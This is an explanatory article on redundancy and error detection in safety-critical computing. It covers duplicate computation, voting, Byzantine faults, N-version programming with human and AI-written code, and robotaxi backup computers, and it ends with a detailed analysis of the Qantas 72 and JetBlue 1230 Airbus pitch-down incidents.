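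Software could compare the final results instead, but two chips that are working correctly can get different results if they add the same numbers in a different order, because computers round after each addition. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

An exact comparison would therefore raise false alarms. Allowing small differences avoids these alarms but leaves small errors undetected. Developers can also force both chips to add in the same order, as Google did to make its Gemini training repeatable, though this can slow the calculation.

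### Cheaper ways to calculate twice

A single GPU can run the same calculation twice and compare the results. *Enabling Software Resilience in GPGPU Applications via Partial Thread Protection* (2021) cites measurements in which this increased running time by more than 90%, whether the software duplicated whole programs, threads or single instructions. If a new image arrives every 25 milliseconds, a network that normally needs 10 milliseconds per image would take 19 with a 90% overhead and still keep up, but one that needs 15 would take 28.5 and fall behind.

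When running some neural network layers, a GPU has spare capacity to repeat the calculations. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) explains that a layer's speed is limited either by arithmetic or by how fast data arrives from memory. Suppose a GPU can do 100 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, and a layer needs only 20 operations per byte. The arithmetic circuits are idle 80% of the time, so they could repeat every calculation with little or no delay.

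The second calculation adds little overhead here because it reuses data the GPU has already loaded. If a weight in memory is wrong, both calculations use it. A defective circuit can also make the same mistake twice, so the software has to send the two calculations to different parts of the chip.

Smaller processors can also check a large one. Wang and colleagues combined one fast core with four small ones, each with about a fifteenth of its area. The hardware divides the program into short segments and records the register state at the start and end of each, along with every value the fast core reads from or writes to memory. The small cores rerun the segments and check that they get the same results. They can keep up with the fast core because they work on different segments at the same time.

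The checking added 27% to the chip area, 29% to the power and about 2% to the running time, whereas lockstep adds more than 100% to both area and power. With only two small cores, programs took 61% longer because the fast core often had to wait.

Wang and colleagues injected 50,000 to 100,000 faults per test program into a simulation of the fast core. The small cores detected more than 65% of them, mostly within 4 microseconds. About 30% were masked, and fewer than 2% crashed the system before the small cores could detect them. These results suggest that almost none of the faults caused silent errors. However, the small cores take their input from the fast core's record, so they would repeat a calculation on a wrong value from memory, as a lockstep pair would.

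Earlier designs of this type checked ordinary programs but not the operating system. In one set of tests, the operating system accounted for only about 5% of the running time, but leaving it unchecked still kept coverage below the 97% that ASIL C requires. In a second set, which used programs typical of embedded devices, coverage was below 90% for nearly all of them.

This method is for general-purpose processors, but *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* describes a similar idea for neural networks, in which a small accelerator with less precise arithmetic checks a large one. The small accelerator can detect only large deviations, but this may be enough to catch many of the worst errors, such as those caused by a flip in the top exponent bit.

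### Duplicating only the sensitive parts

*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a commercial neural-network accelerator could meet the ASIL D limit without full duplication. The Ethos-U55 is a small accelerator for embedded devices that Arm sells in four sizes. The study simulated it running two image classifiers and a speech recogniser, with more than 2 million injected faults for each network. The simulations assumed that the memories already had error-correcting codes or similar protection.

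The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT applies to a whole driving chip, so Tyagi and colleagues gave the accelerator a share based on its area. This allowed 0.1 to 0.23 silent corruptions per 10¹⁵ inferences, depending on the accelerator's size. All four sizes exceeded the limit. The researchers then compared ways of protecting the accelerator's six main blocks:

| Protection | Extra area | Within the limit? |
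|---|---|---|
| Duplicating almost every block and comparing the outputs | About 100% | Yes |
| Replacing the one-bit storage cells in the logic with ones that are harder to flip | About 60% | No, but close |
| Duplicating the most sensitive blocks and using the tougher cells in others | 38% or 53% | Yes |

The paper gives 38% in its summary but 53% in its results. The two most sensitive blocks were the one that orders data moving through the accelerator and the one that decodes the weights. The block that applies activation functions is about as large as the data-ordering block, but its errors mattered much less, partly because activation functions can mask them.

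Selective duplication saves less as the accelerator grows. The largest version can do 256 multiplications at once, and the lowest-overhead protection that met its limit duplicated five of the six blocks. Chips that run driverless cars do many thousands of multiplications at once, so selective duplication may save little on them.

There are also reasons to doubt that the protected versions meet ASIL D. The paper states the accelerator's limit as 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, but the limits it applied correspond to 1.2 to 2.7 FIT at its assumed 0.3 milliseconds per inference. If the lower figures were intended, the protection would have to be ten times as effective. The study also counts only alpha particles, and including neutrons would raise the number of errors.

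## Redundant computers and voting

Cores in lockstep usually sit on one chip and share its power supply, so a single fault can stop them all. Aircraft and spacecraft therefore often carry several complete computers. The designs differ mainly in what happens when the computers disagree.

### Two out of three

In triple modular redundancy, three identical units do the same work, and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them share. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated how much this helps. Let R be the probability that one unit works for a whole mission. Assume that the units fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system then works in two cases:

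- All three units work, which has a probability of R³.
- Exactly two units work. Any of the three can be the failed one, so the probability is 3 × R² × (1 − R).

Adding the two gives

reliability of three units = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

| R | Chance that one unit fails | Chance that the three-unit system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% |
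| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.37 | 63% | 69% |

When the probability R that a unit is still working is below 0.5, three units with voting are less reliable than one, because the system needs two working units and each unit is more likely to have failed than not.

R falls as the mission gets longer. If a unit runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails, R is 0.99 for a 10-hour flight but only 0.37 for a 1,000-hour mission without repairs. Tripling the whole computer would make the long mission less likely to succeed. Lyons and Vanderkulk instead divide the computer into modules, triple each module and vote after each one. With 60 modules, the 1,000-hour mission succeeds 95% of the time, because two failures defeat the system only if they occur in two copies of the same module.

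The formula treats every failure as lasting until the end of the mission. Voting works far better when errors disappear sooner. Suppose each unit goes wrong once per 1,000 hours. If errors stay in memory until a reload every 10 hours, two units go wrong between the same two reloads about once in 33,000 hours. If each error lasts only 25 milliseconds, two errors overlap about once in 24 billion hours.

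### When the voter fails

A single voter can bring down the whole system if it fails. If the voter works 99.9% of the time and each unit works 99% of the time, the chance of system failure is 0.13%, compared with 0.03% if the voter never failed. The voter accounts for more than three quarters of that 0.13%.

Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore triple the voter too. Each of the three voters feeds one of the three units in the next stage, so a failed voter does no more harm than a failed unit. But more voters mean more parts that can fail. In their example, the mission lasts as long as the computer's average life and the voters are 99.9% reliable. Reliability peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules, and falls if the computer is divided further.

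The three results must still be combined into one movement. Several actuators can do this mechanically by pushing on the same control surface, so that the healthy ones overpower the faulty one.

### Voting, monitoring and backup

Voting is one of three common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Response to a wrong output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Two units outvote the third, and the task continues | It needs three full computers with matching inputs |
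| Command computer with a separate monitor | The pair disconnects | Something else has to take over |
| Main system with a simpler backup | The backup takes control, often only to stop safely | Something has to detect that the main system is wrong |

In a command-and-monitor pair, one computer sends commands and the other checks them, usually by calculating the same output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe such a comparison in the Airbus A310, where two different programs on different microprocessors control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay. It can do this without identifying the faulty program because the crew can land safely using backup procedures. Swedish railway engineers also used two programs for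 signals near Gothenburg, and a disagreement between them turned the lights red.

An airliner can't do without its main flight controls, so later Airbus models have several command-and-monitor pairs for them. If each computer works with probability 0.99, both computers in a pair work with probability 0.98. The probability that two pairs both drop out is about 0.04%, close to the 0.03% for voting. The two pairs need four computers instead of three, but they prevent a single faulty computer from keeping control and don't need a central voter.

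Spacecraft designers have mixed these methods. NASA describes early space computers that used three-way voting for their logic circuits but only two copies of the memory. When one memory had an error, the computer immediately switched to the other, and it kept running unless both memories failed at the same location. Two copies are enough for memory if each has check bits that show which one is wrong.

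The Space Shuttle combined voting with a backup. During launch and landing, four computers ran identical software, and a fifth ran simpler software from a different company. An astronaut had to press a button to hand control to the fifth computer, and no crew ever needed to in flight.

### Backup computers in driverless cars

An undated page from Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service, describes a secondary computer that always runs in the background. If this computer detects that the primary one has failed, it brings the car to a safe stop. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (August 2026) describes a more equal arrangement, "like two independent engines". Both halves work in parallel during normal driving, and if one has a fault, the other takes over.

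Waymo doesn't explain how the computer detects the fault. Silent corruption is harder to detect than a crash. If the two halves split the work instead of duplicating it, the computer has no second result to compare with the first, so the healthy half may never take over.

The August description also does not specify whether the car finishes its trip on one half or only stops. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the safety plan the company sent to a California regulator in January, says the software can bring the car to a minimal risk condition when it meets conditions outside its approved limits, such as widespread snow. After a computer fault, the half that still works would have to carry out such a manoeuvre.

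Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, adds a check on driving decisions. According to Zoox (2026), a separate collision checker with its own perception and algorithms examines each path the main system plans and intervenes if the path is unsafe. The checker could catch a silent corruption that would be missed by a backup that takes over only when the main computer crashes. But it protects against a hardware fault only if the fault can't reach both systems, for example through shared memory or a shared power supply.

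Zoox also says that it injects faults into the software and hardware to test how the vehicle reaches a safe state, but it gives no results. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox also leaves out its fleet's current overall crash risk. Three weeks before publishing its safety framework, Zoox had recalled its entire fleet of 105 robotaxis because one of them missed thick smoke in Las Vegas and drove up to an active fire. The report doesn't explain what the collision checker did. One possibility is that neither perception system treated smoke as a reason to stop, in which case the second system didn't help because it made the same error as the first.

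### Byzantine faults

Voting depends on all healthy units starting from the same data. A faulty part can prevent this by sending different values to different units. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals in an imaginary Byzantine army, some of whom are traitors.

A hardware fault can make redundant computers disagree without any malicious behavior. Suppose computer A reads a sensor and sends the result to computers B and C. A's transmitter is weak, so the voltage on the wire is halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. B reads it as 1 and C reads it as 0. Both then calculate correctly from different inputs, so their outputs differ even though neither is faulty.

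Exchanging messages doesn't solve the problem for three computers. B has received 1 from A, and C reports that it received 0. There are two possible explanations:

- A is faulty and sent different values.
- A is healthy and sent 1 to both, but C is faulty and reports the wrong value.

B can't tell whether A or C is faulty. If C is faulty, B has to use 1, because that is what the healthy computer A sent. B has the same evidence if A is faulty, so it has to use 1 then too. By the same reasoning, C has to use the 0 it received. So if A is faulty, B and C end up with different values.

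Adding a fourth computer, D, solves this problem. B, C and D each pass on the value they received from A, and each takes the majority of the three values. If A sends 1, 0 and 1, all three computers have the same three values and choose 1. If A is healthy and sends 1 to all three, but a faulty C passes on 0, B and D each have two 1s and one 0 and still choose 1.

In general, tolerating f such faults takes 3f + 1 participants, so two faults need seven. This assumes that every message arrives on time but carries no signature. If A signed its messages in a way that no fault could imitate, C could forward the signed original, and B would see that A had sent two different values. Three computers would then be enough for one fault. Without signatures, the fourth participant can be a simple circuit that receives values and passes them on, rather than a full computer.

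### Failures with a shared cause

The voting formula is very sensitive to its assumption that units fail independently. If each unit fails 1% of the time, and 5% of those failures come from a cause that hits every unit at once, such as a power cut or a bug in a shared processor design, then all the units fail together 0.05% of the time.

| Number of units | System failures if all causes are independent | System failures if 5% are shared |
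|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.05% |

Adding two more units almost eliminates the independent failures, but shared failures still happen 0.05% of the time however many units there are. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system. Redundant computers also failed to prevent the two airliner pitch-downs.

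A solar storm has a similar but milder effect. Its particles hit each computer separately, but simultaneous errors in two computers become far more frequent, as do double errors in memory.

Separate power supplies, wiring and locations remove some shared causes of failure. Removing a shared design bug requires different designs. Each main flight computer in the Boeing 777, for example, contains processors of three different makes. Engineers can also have several teams write the software separately, a method known as N-version programming. This helps to the extent that the teams make different mistakes.

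### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system from the same specification. The programs read radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs.

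Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, that number would have been about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistakes. The specification asks whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes between the two universities as well as within them, so the mistakes can't all be due to one teacher or one group of friends.

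The sharpest critic was Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming. He argued that a "casual programming process" with classroom programmers was not a fair test of the method, and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. In his own group's study, six teams wrote flight-control software. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that different mistakes can still make programs fail on the same input, and that Avižienis's group had not measured how often this happened. They also argue that his group's specification was so detailed that it left the teams little room to differ. Their best evidence is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, used a method much closer to Avižienis's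 and also found that failures were not independent.

Voting is still useful. In the original experiment, a single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40, which made the software roughly 17 times as reliable. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million if the failures had been independent, an improvement of more than 600 times.

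AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents from five vendors. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

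Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single program averages 173 failures. Voting removes the errors of an outlier like this, but in groups where two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, the vote was wrong as often as those two were.

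Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 224 problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of that gain. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

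These experiments concern mistakes in the programs, not random hardware faults. Three identical programs on separate computers protect against a particle strike as well as three different programs do.

### Copies of one network or different networks

Voting can likewise detect hardware faults in computers running a neural network, but not flaws in the network itself. If three accelerators run identical copies of a network on the same image and add numbers in the same order, their outputs should match to the last bit. Any difference, however small, reveals a fault. But if the network never learned to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair, all three copies miss the pedestrian, and voting doesn't detect the error because their outputs agree.

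The copies also need separate memory. If all three load their weights from the same damaged file, they agree on the wrong output.

Different networks can catch some of each other's learned mistakes, but they also disagree often when the hardware is healthy. Two image classifiers with error rates of 20% and 30%, the range that Rahman and colleagues measured on ImageNet, must disagree on at least 10% of images, because the worse one misclassifies at least that many images that the better one gets right. At 40 images a second, that is at least 14,400 disagreements an hour. If there were one hardware fault per million hours, practically none of these disagreements would be due to the hardware.

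The experiments with written programs suggest that different networks also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, especially if they were trained on similar data. Some scenes are hard for every network, just as some geometric conditions were hard for every group of programmers. The effect could be much larger or smaller in driving networks.

A car could use both methods. It would run two identical copies of a network and compare their outputs exactly to find hardware faults, and it would compare those outputs loosely with a different network's to find large mistakes. This would take three times the computing power of one network, or less if the third network is smaller.

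Combining the outputs is also harder than counting votes. For a single number such as a steering angle, the voter can take the middle value. If three networks give 2.0, 2.3 and 40 degrees, it outputs 2.3, whereas the average would be 14.8. For a planned path, averaging can be dangerous even when every network is working correctly. If one network steers 1.5 metres to the left of an obstacle and another 1.5 metres to the right, both paths are safe, but the average path runs straight into the obstacle.

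### Choosing a threshold

When the outputs of healthy computers differ, the comparison has to ignore differences below a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one lets real faults through.

Suppose two different networks each calculate the angle of a car's front wheels. On healthy hardware, the differences between them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 0.9 metres from the lane line, and its axles are 2.8 metres apart. A steering error pushes it sideways with an acceleration of

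speed² × error in radians ÷ distance between the axles.

The last column of the table shows how soon the car would cross the line if a fault caused a lasting error just under the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms at 40 comparisons per second | Time until the car crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 degrees | 6,600 an hour | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.4 degrees | 9 an hour | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.6 degrees | One every 3,500 hours | 0.7 seconds |

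In a fleet that drives 500 million hours a year, even the highest threshold would cause about 140,000 false alarms. If every alarm made a car stop on a motorway, the protection could easily cause more accidents than the faults do.

A delay reduces false alarms, as in the A310. If the system reacts only after three disagreements in a row, the 0.4-degree threshold gives one false alarm in about 27 million hours, but the reaction comes 50 milliseconds later. This false alarm rate is far too optimistic for a camera, because it is calculated as if each comparison were independent of the last. Consecutive images show almost the same scene, so two networks that disagree about one image will probably disagree about the next.

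The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption. Networks tend to disagree most in scenes unlike those in their training data, such as roadworks at night or a lorry lying across the road. False alarms would therefore cluster in difficult situations, where the car may have the least time to hand over control or stop.

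## Two airliners that pitched down

Two Airbus airliners, a Qantas A330 in 2008 and a JetBlue A320 in 2025, suddenly pitched nose down in cruise without a command from their pilots. Both had redundant flight-control computers. A particle strike is a suspected but unproven trigger in both cases. Both aircraft ran conventional control programs, not neural networks, so investigators of the Qantas accident could trace the failure rule by rule.

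### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The aircraft had three air data units, which supply the flight-control computers with measurements such as airspeed and altitude. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one unit began sending false values at 12:40 local time. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control amid false warnings that the aircraft was close to a stall or flying too fast.

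Two minutes later, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his control stick immediately, but this had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Less than three minutes after that, it pitched down again, less severely, and lost another 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

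The accident injured at least 110 passengers and 9 crew members, 12 of them seriously. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seatbelt up to the ceiling. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened.

### How the filter let the spikes through

The important false value was the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when they receive a dangerously high value.

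For most measurements, the computers took the middle of the three units' values, so one faulty unit couldn't affect the result. But the angle-of-attack sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, which had sensors on opposite sides, and added a filter to catch false values:

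1. The computers compared all three values 25 times a second. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a unit's value stayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, the computers stopped using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with unit 3. They also suspended, for this one reading, a limit on how fast the result could change.

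The third rule was meant to stop the computers relying on old data. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the aircraft could safely use a stored value during a fast manoeuvre, so the computers had to accept a new value before they could store one again.

The filter could handle a single spike, a steady drift or a permanent jump. It failed if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when the period ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator with this sequence:

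| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Response of the computers | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | Sends the correct value | They average units 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Sends a false value | They keep the last good result | 2.3° |
| Less than 1 second | Returns to the correct value | They keep unit 1 in use, because the spike was short | 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | Sends 50.6° in a second spike | They accept the average of 50.6° and 2.3° | 26° |
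| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | Continues the second spike | They keep using the average | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | Returns to the correct value | They reduce the result gradually, because of the limit on its rate of change | Falling from 26° |

The false angle of 26 degrees activated two protections at once. One, designed to prevent a stall, moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that control pitch) by 4 degrees. The other, which counteracts the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6 degrees. Both stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, so the captain's stick had no effect at first.

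A larger spike would have done less harm. If it had reached about 58 degrees instead of 50.6, the average would have exceeded 30 degrees, and the computers would have switched to a mode without the stall protection, leaving only 6 degrees of elevator movement.

### Why redundancy didn't help

The A330 had three primary flight-control computers, each with a command channel and a monitoring channel. The two channels read the air data at slightly different times, so after the second spike they calculated different elevator positions. Because of this mismatch, the first computer gave up control of the elevators, but only after they had moved.

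A second computer took over and caused the second pitch-down because it ran the same filter on the same false data. Switching computers could have helped only if the fault had been in the first computer. Further disagreements between channels then switched the system to the mode without stall protection.

Airbus had written the filter after a test flight in December 1991, in which an earlier version rejected the one correct sensor because the other two were wrong. The ATSB found that Airbus had anticipated in its safety assessment that a false angle of attack could cause a pitch-down. But Airbus identified only one way this could happen, which was for two air data units to fail in the same way at the same time, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. It knew that spikes sometimes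 occurred, but had never seen one unit produce so many.

The A330 and the similar A340 had flown more than 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and this was the only known case of one unit's false data causing a pitch-down. That is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 36 FIT. The ATSB classified the effect as "hazardous", for which European guidance allows up to 100 FIT, so the design met the requirement. It would not have met the 1 FIT limit for a catastrophic failure.

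A rate based on one event is very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 200 FIT, so the true rate could have been twice the limit.

### What went wrong in the air data unit

The unit sent each measurement as a 32-bit word, which included a label such as "altitude" and a number. The ATSB found that the unit's processor sometimes attached the label of one measurement to the number of another. The same bit stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude and 45 degrees in an angle of attack, so an altitude of 37,000 feet labelled as an angle of attack would read as about 50.8 degrees. The flight recorder stored angles in steps of about a third of a degree and would have recorded this as 50.6 degrees, which matches the size of the spikes.

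The unit's own checks did not detect the mix-up. The unit added the parity bit afterwards, so the bit was correct for the false word. Its range check ran before the mix-up, and 50.6 degrees was within the plausible range anyway. The unit marked most of its position and motion data as invalid but sent the false air data as valid.

A separate bit flip for each spike is a poor explanation, because the spikes continued until the crew switched the unit off after landing and the same wrong values came up repeatedly. The ATSB considered it much more likely that a single event had disrupted how the processor stored or retrieved data. The unit worked normally after a restart, and extensive tests did not reproduce the problem.

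### Was a particle the trigger?

The ATSB examined software bugs, corrupted software, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each an unlikely trigger. It still had too little evidence to tell whether a particle strike was responsible.

Several facts are consistent with a particle strike. The unit's main processor module had no error-correcting code for its working memory. Northrop Grumman built the unit in 2002 and added error-correcting code in a redesign later that year. The company calculated that radiation would flip a bit in the older module about once every 51,000 hours. A restart cleared the problem, as it would clear a wrong bit left by a transient fault.

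A particle strike can happen without unusual radiation, and there was none that day. The ATSB estimated about 1,000 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour at the aircraft's position, nearly 80 times the usual sea-level reference value.

The same unit had behaved this way in September 2006, which is the best evidence against a purely random strike. A third case, in December 2008, involved a unit built in the same month with very similar parts. Northrop Grumman had made more than 8,000 units of this model. If three events were spread at random among 8,000 units, the chance of two of them happening to the same unit would be about 1 in 2,700.

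The ATSB concluded that the unit probably had a slight hardware weakness that made it vulnerable to some rare trigger. That trigger could still have been a particle, since chips from different batches can differ tenfold in sensitivity to radiation.

A beam test might have helped settle the question. In 2005, Northrop Grumman had exposed two units of this model to neutrons. They failed in other ways but produced no spikes. Only one test run used the older type of processor module, and the neutrons did not cover the full range of energies found in the atmosphere. An expert advised the ATSB to test the affected units with a wider range of energies. Airbus and Northrop Grumman thought this wasn't worthwhile, partly because more common failures might stop the unit before the rare spikes appeared.

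### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the record of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is leading the investigation, as reproduced by the independent research site NTSB Reports.

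According to a preliminary description by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the aircraft pitched down for about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. This probably happened while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. These computers move the elevators and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll.

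JetBlue told the US regulator that the autopilot had stayed on and that the airline's technical staff had traced the problem to the aircraft's second ELAC, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Mechanics replaced that computer. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* reports that 15 people went to hospital and that the aircraft later returned to service.

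### The recall

On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC with the earlier L103+. EASA, the European regulator, made this mandatory the same day. From 29 November, an aircraft with an L104 computer could not carry passengers until the airline had modified or replaced the computer, but it could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, the Belgian solar data centre. By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still waiting for the change.

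The matter was urgent because the possible outcome was much worse than what happened to Flight 1230. Airbus warned that an unwanted elevator movement could, in the worst case, put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear.

In July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). L104 remains banned, but airlines may now install later versions that Airbus has approved, as well as L103+.

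### Three descriptions of the cause

Public statements about the cause differ in their wording:

| Source | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Airbus, alert to airlines, November 2025 | A vulnerability of the ELAC hardware with L104 software "in case of exposure to solar flares" |
| Airbus, press statement, November 2025 | "Intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" |
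| NTSB, factual record | A concern with the ELAC's software design, as a "possible contributing factor" |
| EASA, directive of July 2026 | A malfunction of the ELAC, as a "possible contributing factor" |

Neither the NTSB record nor the directive mentions radiation, but they aren't independent evidence against it, because both attribute their statements to a preliminary assessment by Airbus.

The three explanations can all be true. A particle strike would be the fault, the corrupted data would be the error, and the unwanted elevator movement would be the failure. The software design would matter because it determines whether the computer detects the error in time. The recall fits this explanation, because Airbus and EASA considered the earlier software version safe to fly even though particles strike the hardware just as often with either version.

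The recall would also make sense if L104 had a bug unrelated to radiation. Airbus's main evidence against this appears to come from tests on a simulator that included real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts. According to SIDC, the investigators used these tests to rule out every scenario except a particle strike. Airbus has not published the tests, so outsiders can't judge how complete the list of scenarios was. The Qantas investigation also eliminated most other triggers, but the ATSB still considered that insufficient to conclude that a particle strike was the cause.

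The NTSB's investigation was still open in late August 2026, and no final report appears to have come out since. The record does not include what investigators found when they examined the aircraft's ELACs at Thales, which developed them.

### The missing solar storm

Visual Approach, an aviation consultancy, objected to Airbus's press statement because satellites measured no burst of solar protons on 30 October or in the week before, and solar activity was unusually low. It suggests, in an openly invented dialogue, that engineers may have mentioned a solar flare only as an example and managers then treated it as the explanation.

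The satellite data are strong evidence against a solar storm as the trigger, but they provide little evidence about cosmic rays, which flip bits at cruising altitude every day. SIDC also notes that no proton event was under way and considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause.

Visual Approach adds that it knows of no similar incident during the solar storm of 11 to 13 November, when airlines were still flying with L104. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a failure rare enough to have appeared only once would probably not have recurred with so little added exposure. Even if the storm's peak, almost ten times the normal radiation, had lasted two hours and affected every aircraft, the fleet would have received only about as much radiation as in 20 normal hours.

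Both articles contain errors about the incidents. Visual Approach writes that the JetBlue pilots took manual control, but JetBlue and EASA both state that the autopilot stayed engaged. SIDC writes that Australian investigators considered a bit flip on Qantas Flight 72 extremely unlikely, but the investigators left the question open. These errors don't affect the satellite data, but they are a reason not to rely on either article for the sequence of events on board.

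A cosmic ray is therefore a plausible trigger for the JetBlue incident, unlike a solar storm, but the public evidence doesn't establish that radiation was involved.

In May 2026, Daniels, who helped write the A380's landing-gear software, offered a more specific explanation, which he calls a guess. He suspects that L104 added functions that the other channels didn't cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data. This would explain how a single wrong bit could move the elevators, but Airbus has released nothing that confirms it.

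Daniels is also surprised that the upset happened so soon after the software's release, and infers that bit flips must be fairly common. One incident is weak evidence for that, and an early failure is just as consistent with an ordinary bug in new software.

### Where the protections failed and what limited the harm

The Qantas flight shows how redundancy can fail even when most parts work. Two of the three air data units sent correct values throughout, and the computers followed their program. But the rule for combining the three values, which all the primary computers shared, let one unit's error through for a fraction of a second.

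On the JetBlue flight, the suspected fault was in a computer that moved the elevators, not in its source of data, so another computer could help if it took over quickly enough. The French description suggests that the pitch-down happened around the time of the switch, but the public record doesn't explain why the ELAC's protections didn't prevent the movement. If Daniels is right, the protection was missing for some functions. The protection could also have been present but too slow.

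| | Qantas 72 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected part | One of three air data units | One elevator and aileron computer |
| Protection that failed | The filter that combined the three units' values | Unknown |
| Autopilot | Disconnected two minutes earlier | Stayed on and corrected the pitch |
| Altitude lost | 690 feet, then 400 feet | About 100 feet |
| People injured | At least 119 of 315, 12 seriously | 22 of 124, none seriously |

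Altitude gave both aircraft time to recover. Near the ground, the A330's design would have limited the effect of the false data. The protection that added 6 degrees of elevator didn't operate at landing speeds or with the landing gear down. Below 500 feet, the stall protection activated only after two seconds of high angle-of-attack readings, but the computers would have rejected the unit after a spike of more than one second. In Airbus's simulations of a pitch-down just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

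The A330's pilots could also have prevented the pitch-down by switching off the faulty unit's air data, but they received no message to do so. A week after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for switching it off. When another Qantas A330 had the same problem in December 2008, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second rule and programmed the computers to reject a unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping.

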